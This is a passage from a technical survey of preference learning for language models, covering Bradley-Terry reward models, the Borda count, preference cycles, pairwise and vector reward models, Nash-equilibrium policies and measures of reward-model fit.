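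Reinforcement learning can also turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. Engineers usually penalize a language model for moving away from its original answers. With penalty strength τ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of an answer with score s by a factor proportional to e^(s/τ). If A and C were equally likely at first, a score gap of 0.134 makes A about four times as likely as C when τ is 0.1, but more than 600,000 times as likely when τ is 0.01.

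### Average win rates and the Borda count

The fitted scores predict the right number of wins for each option, even if they are wrong about individual pairs. This is because raising an option's score slightly changes the total loss in proportion to its predicted wins minus its actual wins, and this difference must be zero at the minimum. When the raters compared A and B twice as often as the other pairs, A took part in three of every four comparisons and won an average of 1.67 of those three. The fitted scores predict the same number: 2 × 0.567 + 0.533 = 1.67.

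If raters compare all pairs equally often, options with higher average win rates get higher scores. Suppose X scores higher than Y. The model then predicts that X is more likely than Y to beat any third option, and more likely than not to beat Y. X's predicted average win rate is therefore higher than Y's, and so is its actual one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that this ranking is the same as that of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs, a separate score for every option and a small penalty on large scores. The sampling assumption matters because, with extra comparisons of A and B, the model gives the three answers different scores even though each has a Borda count of 50%.

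Additive models don't generally follow the Borda count, even with equal sampling. Changing a weight changes the scores of many options at once, so the fit matches predicted and actual totals for each feature instead of each option. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that no rule based on a linear reward can implement the Borda count. In the three-rater example, though, an additive model also scores all the answers equally if raters compare the pairs equally often, because it can set every weight to zero.

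The Borda count can go against the majority even when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, and everyone prefers red to green, so the majority ranking is blue, red, green. But red has the highest average win rate, at 70%, compared with 60% for blue and 20% for green. If each pair is sampled equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model predicts that 58% of people will choose red over blue, but 60% choose blue.

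Red comes first only because green is included. If people compared just red and blue, the model would learn the 60% preference for blue. Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green adds five wins to red's total but only three to blue's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such clone effects, in which adding similar options changes the winner, among the known weaknesses of the Borda count. It also suggests that the rule's tendency to favor widely acceptable options could explain why some language models seem to give safe, average answers, although explicit safety training could have the same effect.

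Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences under this rule. If the three people who like blue best pretended to rank red last, red's average win rate would fall to 40% and green's would rise to 50%, so blue would come first.

### Cycles among many answers

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward can score the majority's preferred answer higher in every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. This requirement is looser than the Bradley-Terry model's because the reward doesn't have to reflect the size of each majority.

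Checking groups of three answers is enough to detect a cycle, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle.

With only three answers, cycles are fairly rare. Liu and colleagues simulated groups in which a random share of people held each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the groups had a cycle. If three raters each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, which is also about 6%.

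With more answers, a cycle becomes almost certain. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one of these groups has a cycle is 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 300 answers, it is 99.7%. Liu and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of raters, if there are at least three, the chance that there is no cycle falls exponentially as the number of answers grows.

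This result depends on how the raters form their rankings. Liu and colleagues assume that each rater draws a strict ranking independently of the others. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general version, each answer has a weight λ between two fixed positive limits, and a rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each answer from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. The fixed limits rule out answers so bad that almost everyone would reject them.

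In this model, a random rater prefers answer i to answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with s = ln λ, so a reward model could fit the whole population's preferences exactly. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. For a fixed set of answers with different weights, a large enough panel would almost never produce a cycle. The theorem therefore shows that a reward can't match every majority on a small panel, but not that the wider population has circular preferences.

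A single cycle may also do little harm. When three raters rank answers at random, about one in 18 groups of three answers forms a cycle, however many answers there are. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The fourth answer also has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally sampled pairs would score it highest. But Liu and colleagues also show that such overall winners become rare as the number of answers, n, grows. With three raters, the chance that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

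### One label per pair

Extra labels cost money, so developers often collect only one judgement of each pair of answers. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies what a reward model learns if exactly one rater judges each pair of answers to a prompt. Different people may judge different pairs, and even one person's judgements may form a cycle.

Each recorded win rate is then either 0% or 100%, so the model ranks answers by how many comparisons they won. An answer that beat all the others has the most wins, so it gets the highest score. If the labels match a strict ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking. If three answers form a cycle, each has one win and they all get the same score. Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps explain why reward models work well despite the failures that voting theory predicts.

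But the theorem is about the recorded labels, which may not match what most people prefer. Suppose a randomly chosen person judges each pair of colours in the earlier example. Blue wins both its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, so the model gives all three the same score. Blue, the majority's favourite, therefore comes first only 36% of the time, even though the model always gives the highest score to a colour that wins both its recorded comparisons.

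A single label also doesn't show the size of the majority, since a 51% preference and a 99% preference can produce the same label. A reward network shares its weights across prompts, so single labels on many similar pairs can act like repeated labels on one pair. The model may then again favour options with high average win rates.

The assumption that every pair has a label is also strong. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of having a rater rank four to nine answers, which gives a comparison for every pair. But comparisons taken from a single ranked list never form a cycle.

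When several people judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their labels with the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote (the Copeland rule). Blue now comes first, with two wins to red's one and green's none. But this method treats a 51% majority like a unanimous vote and requires more labels. It also can't resolve the three raters' cycle, because A, B and C still have one win each.

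### Correcting errors or losing preferences

A cycle among a few options can leave the rest of the ranking intact. Suppose a person ranks five items from A to E and chooses the higher-ranked item in each pair 90% of the time, with every pair compared equally often. The fitted scores are about 2.14, 0.98, 0, −0.98 and −2.14. If she instead chooses D over B 90% of the time, so that B, C and D form a cycle, the scores become about 1.93, 0, 0, 0 and −1.93. A still scores highest and E lowest, but the three items between them are tied.

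A small neural network trained on simulated choices behaved similarly. It recovered the correct order of a list even when 10% of the choices were random. When neighbouring items formed a loop, it gave them closer scores but still learned a reasonable approximation of the overall order. Close scores don't establish that the looped items are almost equally good. B, C and D would get the same equal scores whether the person had no preference and chose between them at random or had a strong circular preference.

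If the cycle comes from occasional mistakes, giving the items similar scores is a sensible temporary compromise, and fitting the cycle exactly would be wrong. For example, a rater who ranks answer A above B and B above C may mistakenly choose C over A, and the model then learns equal scores for all three. If she repeats the comparisons and each choice has a 90% chance of matching her ranking, the model eventually recovers that ranking.

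If one person really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, equal scores erase all three preferences. She may want this on reflection, since an agent that treats the options as equal has no reason to keep paying to swap them. A ranking could instead keep as many of her preferences as possible and reverse the rest. In a cycle of three, this means reversing one preference, but if the cycle is evenly balanced, there is no basis for choosing which. For larger sets of options, finding the ranking that reverses the fewest preferences is NP-hard.

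When the cycle comes from disagreement between raters, equal scores misrepresent every rater. The three people who ranked the answers ABC, BCA and CAB all have a clear favourite, and a model given each rater's identity could predict every choice. But equal scores are easier to defend as a group decision, because each answer is one person's first choice, another's second and another's third. Xiao and colleagues argue that a language model should give such equally supported answers with equal probability. Even a slight imbalance in the comparisons, however, can make the reward model score one of them higher.

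Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the model. It can be the rater's identity, the criterion they were asked to use or the day of the week, as with the adviser who always chose the nearest meeting place. The model averages over these differences, and comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. In one of their examples, most users of a college application chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The model therefore learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the grant out, even though the information matters far more to the students who need it.

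The researchers also tested the effect of combining criteria in real data. In one dataset, raters judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
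|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was less accurate on helpfulness than the model trained only on helpfulness, and it scored harmful answers above harmless ones far more often than the model trained only on harmlessness. This shows that averaging over conflicting judgements can lose information in the separate sets of comparisons, although the experiment didn't test for cycles.

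## Which models can represent a cycle?

A model that scores each option separately can't represent a cycle, because the score differences add up to zero around any loop. To represent one, a model can score each pair of options instead. Let s(x, y) be a score for choosing x over y, which is positive when people prefer x. Swapping the options must change its sign, so that s(y, x) = −s(x, y), but s(x, y) doesn't have to be the difference between separate scores for x and y. We can still get a probability by using s(x, y) in place of the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula.

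### Transforming the differences

Tversky, whose experiments looked for cycles in choices between gambles and applicants, also proposed a model that can produce them. His additive difference model compares two options one attribute at a time, transforms each difference and adds up the results:

s(x, y) = Φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + Φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)).

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of option x on attribute i. Each Φᵢ is an increasing function with Φᵢ(−d) = −Φᵢ(d), so gains and losses of the same size have equal and opposite effects.

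Suppose three answers have these scores for accuracy, kindness and brevity: A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 2, 3). Let Φ be the cube root, which turns a difference of 2 into about 1.26 and −2 into about −1.26.

| Comparison | Differences | Sum of cube roots |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1, −2, 1 | 1 − 1.26 + 1 = 0.74 |
| B over C | 1, 1, −2 | 1 + 1 − 1.26 = 0.74 |
| C over A | −2, 1, 1 | −1.26 + 1 + 1 = 0.74 |

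The model assigns a probability of about 68% to each of three preferences: A over B, B over C and C over A. A plain sum gives all three answers a score of 6. The cycle arises because the cube root shrinks large differences more than small ones, so two leads of 1 outweigh a deficit of 2. If Φ cubes the differences instead, each total is 1 − 8 + 1 = −6, and the cycle reverses.

If each Φᵢ only multiplies the difference by a constant cᵢ, the formula becomes

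s(x, y) = (c₁u₁(x) + … + cₙuₙ(x)) − (c₁u₁(y) + … + cₙuₙ(y)).

This is the ordinary additive model, which can't produce a cycle.

A curved Φ doesn't always produce cycles either. With two attributes and the same Φ for both, Φ(d₁) + Φ(d₂) is positive exactly when d₁ is greater than −d₂, so the model ranks options the same way as the sum d₁ + d₂. The choices of Tversky's employer form a cycle because she treats IQ and experience differently. We can reproduce her choices by counting each year of experience as 1 and transforming an IQ difference d into d³/27, so that 3 points count as 1 and 6 points count as 8. Applicant A then beats B by 2 − 1 = 1, B beats C by the same amount, and C beats A by 8 − 4 = 4.

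The additive difference model still can't represent the diner who wants red wine with steak and white wine with fish. When two meals have the same wine, the wine difference is zero, so the model must rank the same dish higher whichever wine is served. The diner's ranking is complete and transitive, and a scalar model can represent it, even though the additive difference model can represent some cycles that no scalar model can.

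### Sums that allow both cycles and gaps

Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a more general sum, in which any function pᵢ can compare the two values of an attribute. Option x is at least as good as y if

p₁(x₁, y₁) + … + pₙ(xₙ, yₙ) ≥ 0.

Gains and losses can count differently in these functions, so the sum can leave some pairs of options incomparable. Suppose the flat-hunter counts 1 for each attribute on which a flat is better, 0 for a tie and −2 for each attribute on which it is worse. A cheap, distant flat scores 1 − 2 = −1 against an expensive, close one, and the expensive flat also scores −1 against the cheap one. Both scores are negative, so neither flat is at least as good as the other and the two are incomparable.

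With three attributes, the same rule can produce a cycle. Answer A is better than B on accuracy and brevity but worse on kindness, so A scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 against B and counts as at least as good. B scores −2 − 2 + 1 = −3 against A, so the rule ranks A strictly above B. It also ranks B strictly above C and C strictly above A.

Bouyssou and Pirlot replace the sum with any function F of the attribute comparisons. The table shows what each kind of model allows.

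| Model | x is at least as good as y if | Cycles | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Σuᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ Σuᵢ(yᵢ) | No | No |
| Additive difference | ΣΦᵢ(uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)) ≥ 0 | Yes | No |
| Nontransitive additive | Σpᵢ(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Nontransitive decomposable | F(p₁(x₁, y₁), …, pₙ(xₙ, yₙ)) ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes |

Without further conditions, the decomposable model can fit every pattern of preferences over a finite set, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it. It becomes testable if each pᵢ is zero when the two values are equal and F(0, …, 0) is at least zero, because the preferences must then satisfy independence. The diner's preferences violate it. The model rules out gaps in the preferences if swapping the options reverses the sign of every pᵢ and reversing all those signs reverses the sign of F.

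A model that predicts forced choices has to exclude gaps in this way, because P(x over y) and P(y over x) must add up to 1. Bouyssou and Pirlot's general models are therefore better suited to describing which preferences are possible than to training a reward model. Bouyssou and Pirlot also don't offer their results as a way to find the functions.

### Vectors instead of scores

Another way to score pairs is to give each option a vector, v(x), and compare the vectors with the formula

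s(x, y) = v(x)ᵀWv(y).

The matrix W is skew-symmetric, which means that flipping it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry. This ensures that s(y, x) = −s(x, y). The simplest case has two numbers per option and gives

s(x, y) = v₁(x)v₂(y) − v₂(x)v₁(y).

Suppose A has the vector (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (−1, −1). Then

s(A, B) = 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1,

s(B, C) = 0 × (−1) − 1 × (−1) = 1,

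s(C, A) = (−1) × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1.

Each option has a 73% chance of beating the next one in the cycle. We can also recover the Bradley-Terry model by giving every option the vector (r, 1), where r is its reward. The formula then reduces to r(x) − r(y).

A model of this kind can still add up the steps of a clip by giving each step a vector and summing the vectors. One clip's score against another is then the total of the scores for all pairs of steps, with one step from each clip. The model can represent a cycle because it adds vectors instead of single numbers.

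Peter Fishburn developed skew-symmetric bilinear preferences as a theory of choice between gambles. In his theory, the score for one gamble against another is the average score over the pairs of outcomes they might produce. In *Learning and Optimizing with an SSB Representation of Intransitive Preferences on Sets*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and Spanjaard adapt this idea to sets of items. They give each item its own score and add a term for each pair of items in opposing sets.

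In their example, a child is indifferent between a pony and a bicycle. She prefers a bicycle with a bell to one without, but is still indifferent between the pony and the bicycle with the bell. Gilbert and colleagues' model can give the pony and the bicycle 5 points each and the bell 1 point, with a term that removes the bell's point when the other option is a pony. The bicycle with the bell then beats the plain bicycle by 1 point and ties with the pony.

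No set of exact scores for single options can reproduce this pattern, which is the same one as in the small-improvement argument. The pair score can reproduce it, but only as a series of ties. The score is zero both when the child finds two presents equally good and when she can't compare them, so the model can't distinguish the two cases.

### The General Preference Model

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the vector formula in a reward model for language models. A neural network computes each answer's vector from the prompt and the answer. A second component uses only the prompt to set the weight of each pair of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues call this the General Preference Model and prove that, with enough coordinates, it can match any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

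A network trained to read both answers together and predict which one people prefer can also represent cycles. But to compare 100 answers with each other, it has to process 4,950 pairs, while the General Preference Model needs only 100 vectors. Networks that read both answers also tend to give different predictions when the answers swap places. Showing the answers in random order during training reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, whereas the General Preference Model's vector formula rules it out.

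To test whether the General Preference Model, a vector model, can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with AI-generated ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the choices in each dataset, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so no scalar model could have exceeded 67% if the three comparisons were equally common. The experiment shows that the General Preference Model can learn cycles, but not that human raters produce them, because the researchers constructed the cycles.

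### Combining a ranking with a cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, argue that the General Preference Model has trouble when one answer beats all the answers in a cycle. Suppose D is such an answer, and give it the vector (p, q). In the example with three vectors, its scores against A, B and C are

s(D, A) = −q, s(D, B) = p and s(D, C) = q − p.

These always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Huang and colleagues prove that if the vectors have two coordinates, no answer can beat every answer in a cycle. With vectors of any longer fixed length, this is still true for some cycles.

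Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model solves this by adding an ordinary reward to the vector term:

s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + v(x)ᵀWv(y).

If D has a reward of 2 and the vector (0, 0), and the other answers have a reward of 0, D beats each of them with a probability of 88%. A, B and C still form a cycle. In Huang and colleagues' version, every vector has length 1, which limits the cyclic term for a given prompt, so a large enough reward can always outweigh it. In practice they also cap the reward, so it can outweigh the cyclic term only if the cap is high enough.

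The hybrid model is a General Preference Model with longer vectors, since we can put r and a constant in front of the other coordinates. It therefore can't represent any preferences that vector models can't, but it makes a ranking easier to learn. Huang and colleagues compared it with a four-coordinate General Preference Model on artificial data in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Both models first reached about 75% accuracy, which is the expected result of always picking the best answer when it appears and choosing at random within the cycle. They then learned the cycle. The hybrid model completed the first stage sooner and ended with higher accuracy.

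Huang and colleagues also compared the models on RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models. The table gives the percentage of correct results for two language models, Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion). The hybrid model has two vector coordinates as well as the reward.

| Category | Gemma, Bradley-Terry | Gemma, hybrid | Llama, Bradley-Terry | Llama, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
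| Factuality | 45.7 | 47.6 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| Precise instructions | 32.5 | 35.6 | 34.4 | 35.0 |
| Mathematics | 62.3 | 61.8 | 64.5 | 60.1 |
| Safety | 80.7 | 82.0 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| Focus | 77.2 | 79.6 | 90.9 | 94.8 |
| Ties | 37.3 | 39.2 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| Average | 55.9 | 57.6 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The average rises by 1.7 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Llama, but both do worse on mathematics. The ties category tests whether a model separates right answers from wrong ones without imposing an arbitrary order on the right ones. The percentages in this category correspond to counts out of 102, so the gains amount to two more correct results for Gemma and one for Llama. Huang and colleagues nonetheless present these gains as evidence that the hybrid model handles complex preferences well.

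### Better accuracy without cycles

More accurate predictions would be evidence of cyclic preferences only if a scalar model couldn't have made them. RewardBench, on which Zhang and colleagues tested their model, pairs one preferred answer with one rejected answer for each prompt. In most of RewardBench 2, the model has to pick the best of four answers. A scalar model could get every item right on both tests by scoring the right answers highest, so better results on them don't show that people's preferences are cyclic.

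The gains must therefore have another cause, such as more flexible networks or easier training. On RewardBench, the best General Preference Model beat the Bradley-Terry model by 7.4 points with Gemma (82.3% to 74.9%) but by only 1.3 points with Llama (91.9% to 90.6%). If the gain came from cycles in the raters' preferences, a larger scalar model trained on the same comparisons would probably not eliminate most of it.

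Small design choices affect scores about as much as the cyclic term does. When Huang and colleagues removed the component that adjusts the vector term to each prompt, Gemma's average on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.6% to 56.5%. In a version of Llama with four vector coordinates, the same change raised the average from 70.7% to 71.0%. Letting the vectors vary in length raised it to 71.3%, although the model's theory assumes a fixed length.

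The vector term probably helps to rank answers as well as represent cycles. In theory, it contains only cycles if the vectors average to zero. In the Gemma model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so an answer's average vector score against the others depends on its own vector.

The evidence from training chatbots with these models is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared chatbots trained with the two kinds of reward model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers. After three rounds of training, the General Preference Model led to a higher win rate in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4 points, but also to longer answers. After correction for length, the Bradley-Terry model did better in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

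Huang and colleagues got their best results for Gemma from a training schedule that reduces the weight of the cyclic term. In round t, it multiplies the reward difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic term therefore has no weight in the first round and 42% of its usual weight in the third. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this schedule raised the length-corrected win rate by 1.75 points over using the full hybrid model throughout. Starting with a clear ranking may make training more stable, but the schedule's success isn't evidence that cycles are important.

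### Why cycles make fitting harder

Fitting an additive reward model is relatively easy because its log loss is convex. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that a model's log loss is not convex if the model represents each option by its own set of parameters and can produce a cycle.

If a model can represent a cycle, the logarithm of its preference probability cannot be concave in the options' parameters. Let f(a, b) be the probability that an option with parameters a beats one with parameters b. Suppose the options with parameters a, b and c form a cycle, so f(a, b), f(b, c) and f(c, a) are all above 1/2. The average of the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a) is (m, m), where m = (a + b + c)/3. If log f were concave, f(m, m) would be at least the geometric mean of the three probabilities, which is above 1/2. But f(m,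 m) must be exactly 1/2, because the two options are identical.

Makhijani and Ugander therefore accept a likelihood that isn't concave and propose a model based on majority voting. Each option has three hidden scores. In every comparison, the model adds random noise to each of the three differences, and the option ahead on at least two of them wins. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of being ahead on each score, the probability of winning is

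p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₁p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

Suppose the earlier answers score A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 2, 3). Accuracy ranks them A, B, C, kindness ranks them B, C, A, and brevity ranks them C, A, B, which are the same rankings as those of the three raters in the cycle. If each score has the noise that produces the Bradley-Terry formula, A leads B on accuracy with probability 73%, on kindness with 12% and on brevity with 73%. A therefore beats B on at least two of the three scores 58% of the time, and B beats C and C beats A with the same probability. If all the scores were ten times as large, each of these probabilities would be above 99.9%.

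Makhijani and Ugander prove that three scores per option are enough to represent cycles of any length in which each option beats the next with probability as close to 100% as we like. Three scores per option can also match any pairwise probabilities among three options, but not always among five or more.

A simpler model gives each option one random score, with its own average and spread, and the higher draw wins. This can also produce cycles, but only weak ones. If the scores are independent, the probabilities that each option beats the next can't all exceed about 62% in a cycle of three options, or 75% in a cycle of any length.

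Makhijani and Ugander tested their model on seven elections, people's ratings of 100 jokes, and matches between 35 characters in the video game *Street Fighter*. They counted the groups of three with cyclic win rates and found 90 among the 161,700 groups of jokes (0.06%) and 476 among the 6,545 groups of characters (7.3%). Since the election and joke data came from individual rankings, the cycles there can only reflect disagreement between people.

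The majority-vote model's prediction error on the jokes was about a third lower than the next best model's, but the differences on the other datasets were small. All the models could represent cycles, so the comparison doesn't show how much better they are than a scalar model. One of them, the Blade-Chest model from 2016, has a version that adds a skew-symmetric vector term to a scalar score, as the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model later did. To check for poor local maxima, Makhijani and Ugander fitted each model five times from different starting points and found almost equally good solutions every time.

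### A concave likelihood for pairs

The theorem doesn't apply if the parameters describe pairs instead of single options. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) put the log-odds for every pair into a skew-symmetric matrix M and choose its entries to maximize the likelihood. The model sets s(x, y) to the entry for x and y. The log-likelihood is concave in these entries, even if the preferences form cycles.

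If every pair had its own unconstrained entry, the model would learn nothing about pairs that nobody compared. Lee and Chen therefore limit the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This favours matrices that a few patterns largely explain, so comparisons of some pairs help predict others. If the complexity of the matrix stays the same, their bound on the average squared error in the probabilities halves when each option faces four times as many opponents. They also prove that no other method can guarantee a substantially faster improvement in general.

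The method was compared with the Bradley-Terry model on professional matches, with 70% of the records used to choose and fit the models and 30% to test them.

| Data | Players | Pairs that met | Lee and Chen's accuracy | Bradley-Terry accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StarCraft II* | 1,958 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Men's tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, players choose between combat units with different strengths, so one strategy may beat a second and lose to a third. The gain of more than five points is better evidence of structure that a ranking can't capture than the RewardBench results are, because the same players meet many different opponents. The Bradley-Terry model did slightly better on tennis, where the extra flexibility seems unnecessary.

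Lee and Chen estimate that 70% of the groups of three *StarCraft II* players violate stochastic transitivity, but a group can do so without forming a cycle. Suppose player I beats J 60% of the time and K 70% of the time, while K beats J 55% of the time. These results fit the ranking I, K, J, but they count as a violation because I beats K more often than J, even though K usually beats J. The data also come from contests between players, so they don't measure how often people's preferences between chatbot answers form cycles.

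A matrix of pairs has a more practical limitation, since it has no entry for an answer written after training. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a model that avoids this by using known features:

s(x, y) = φ(x)ᵀΘφ(y),

where Θ is a skew-symmetric matrix. Once we know Θ, we can compare any two answers whose features we know. With the Bradley-Terry formula for the probabilities, the log-likelihood is concave in Θ, because s(x, y) is a weighted sum of products of features.

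This extends the additive model. If we add a feature that always equals 1 to the five HelpSteer2 ratings, Θ has 15 free entries. Five are the weights of the additive model, and the other ten describe how two ratings interact across the two answers. Setting those ten to zero gives the additive model, so engineers can check whether the extra terms improve predictions on held-out comparisons.

### Choosing an answer when none is best

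When preferences form a cycle, every option loses to another, so a language model can't simply choose the best answer. Munos and colleagues propose choosing a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer and the one people prefer wins. Formally, the policy solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′),

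where P(π over π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. With a finite set of answers, an equilibrium always exists if the policy can choose at random.

For the three raters whose combined preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium chooses A, B and C with probability one third each. Any fixed answer wins half the time against this mixture. A policy that always chooses A would lose to C two thirds of the time.

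The equilibrium is also more stable than the choice of the answer with the highest reward. In Munos and colleagues' example with three groups of people, replacing two people in a hundred changes which answer has the highest reward, but it changes each answer's probability in the equilibrium by at most two percentage points.

To approximate the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues train a network to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model against a mixture of its current and original versions, using the predicted probability that its answer is preferred as the reward. The network's target for each pair doesn't depend on how often that pair appears in the data, which avoids one of the problems with fitting scores to a cycle. They tested the method on summaries of online posts, with another language model as the judge.

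The equilibrium reflects the diversity of people's preferences, as Munos and colleagues argue, but only when there is a cycle or an exact tie. If A and B are the only answers and 51% of people prefer A, the equilibrium always chooses A, and the other 49% never get the answer they want. It also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so it would still leave out the college grant in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example if most users preferred not to read about it.

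The mixture can also favour an answer with a mediocre average win rate. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. The equilibrium gives C a probability of two thirds and A and B one sixth each, although A has the highest average win rate (65%, against 50% for C and 35% for B). C gets the largest share because it beats A, which would otherwise be the strongest choice. This makes sense against an opponent who exploits every weakness, but a person asking a chatbot for advice is not its opponent.

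If the cycle comes from rating errors, randomizing has no benefit and may give some users a worse answer. Even when the cycle is real, each user receives only one answer, and most people may prefer another answer that the language model could have given.

Researchers also raise practical objections. Zhang and colleagues point out that networks that compare two answers at once need a lot of computation and are biased by the order of the answers. Huang and colleagues object that methods of this kind usually keep the preference model fixed throughout training, so their own method changes the weight of the cyclic term over time. Lee and colleagues note that most research looks for efficient ways to calculate an equilibrium when the preferences are already known. Their own guarantees for learning the preferences from feedback require known features that vary enough across answers, and a procedure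 that can calculate the equilibrium for any estimate of Θ.

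## How are fit and misfit measured?

A reward model can predict choices badly because raters are inconsistent, because their preferences aren't additive, or because those preferences contain cycles. A single measure such as accuracy doesn't distinguish these causes. We can separate them by comparing several models on the same pairs and checking whether signed preference strengths sum to zero around closed loops.

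### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the chosen option the higher score. It depends only on which option scores higher, so a predicted probability of 51% for the chosen option counts as much as one of 99%.

Log loss also depends on the model's confidence. It is 0.67 if the model gave the chosen option a probability of 51%, 0.01 if it gave 99%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%.

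Calibration compares predicted probabilities with how often the predicted choices occur. If a model predicts 80% in 100 comparisons and raters make the predicted choice in only 65, the model is overconfident. But a well-calibrated model can still fit badly. For the three raters whose pooled preferences form a cycle, a model that gives every answer the same score predicts 50% on every pair. If the interface shows the answers in random order, raters choose the left one half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though two thirds of the raters prefer the same answer in each pair.

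Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same best answer. The right order is enough for choosing among finished answers, but the robot example showed that it is not enough for choosing actions with uncertain results.

Accuracy can also fail to reveal a misfit. For the rater who follows the ranking A, B, C 90% of the time on every pair, the Bradley-Terry model has the best possible accuracy, 90%. But its log loss is 0.349, while a model with the right probabilities would have a log loss of 0.325.

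### How accurate any model could be

If a rater chooses A over B 80% of the time, no model can predict more than 80% of those choices on average. As with error rates in the gambling experiments, we can estimate this ceiling by asking the same question twice. A rater who chooses A 80% of the time gives the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people repeated their choice after three days at this same rate. If every pair in that experiment was equally hard, the ceiling was 80%. But if the raters were certain about 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, they would also have repeated 68% of their choices (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), and the ceiling would have been only 68%.

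If the repeat rate is a, the highest accuracy a model can reach is between a and ½ + ½√(2a − 1). For a repeat rate of 68%, that range is 68% to 80%, so a model with 68% accuracy could be as good as possible or 12 points short. Asking about each pair more than twice narrows the range because it shows which pairs are hard.

These estimates assume that the two answers are independent and that the rater's preferences haven't changed. If she remembers her first answer, the estimate is too high. If her preferences shift between sessions, it is too low for predictions within one session.

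The ceiling also depends on whether the model's input identifies the rater. For the three raters in the cycle, the ceiling is 100% with that information and 67% without it.

### Three nested models

To find out why a model falls short, we can fit three models to the same comparisons:

1. an additive model
2. a Bradley-Terry model with a free score for each option
3. a model with a free probability for each pair.

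Each model can fit any preferences that the previous one can. If the loss drops from the first model to the second, the preferences aren't additive in the chosen features. If it drops from the second to the third, they violate the Bradley-Terry model, possibly because they contain a cycle.

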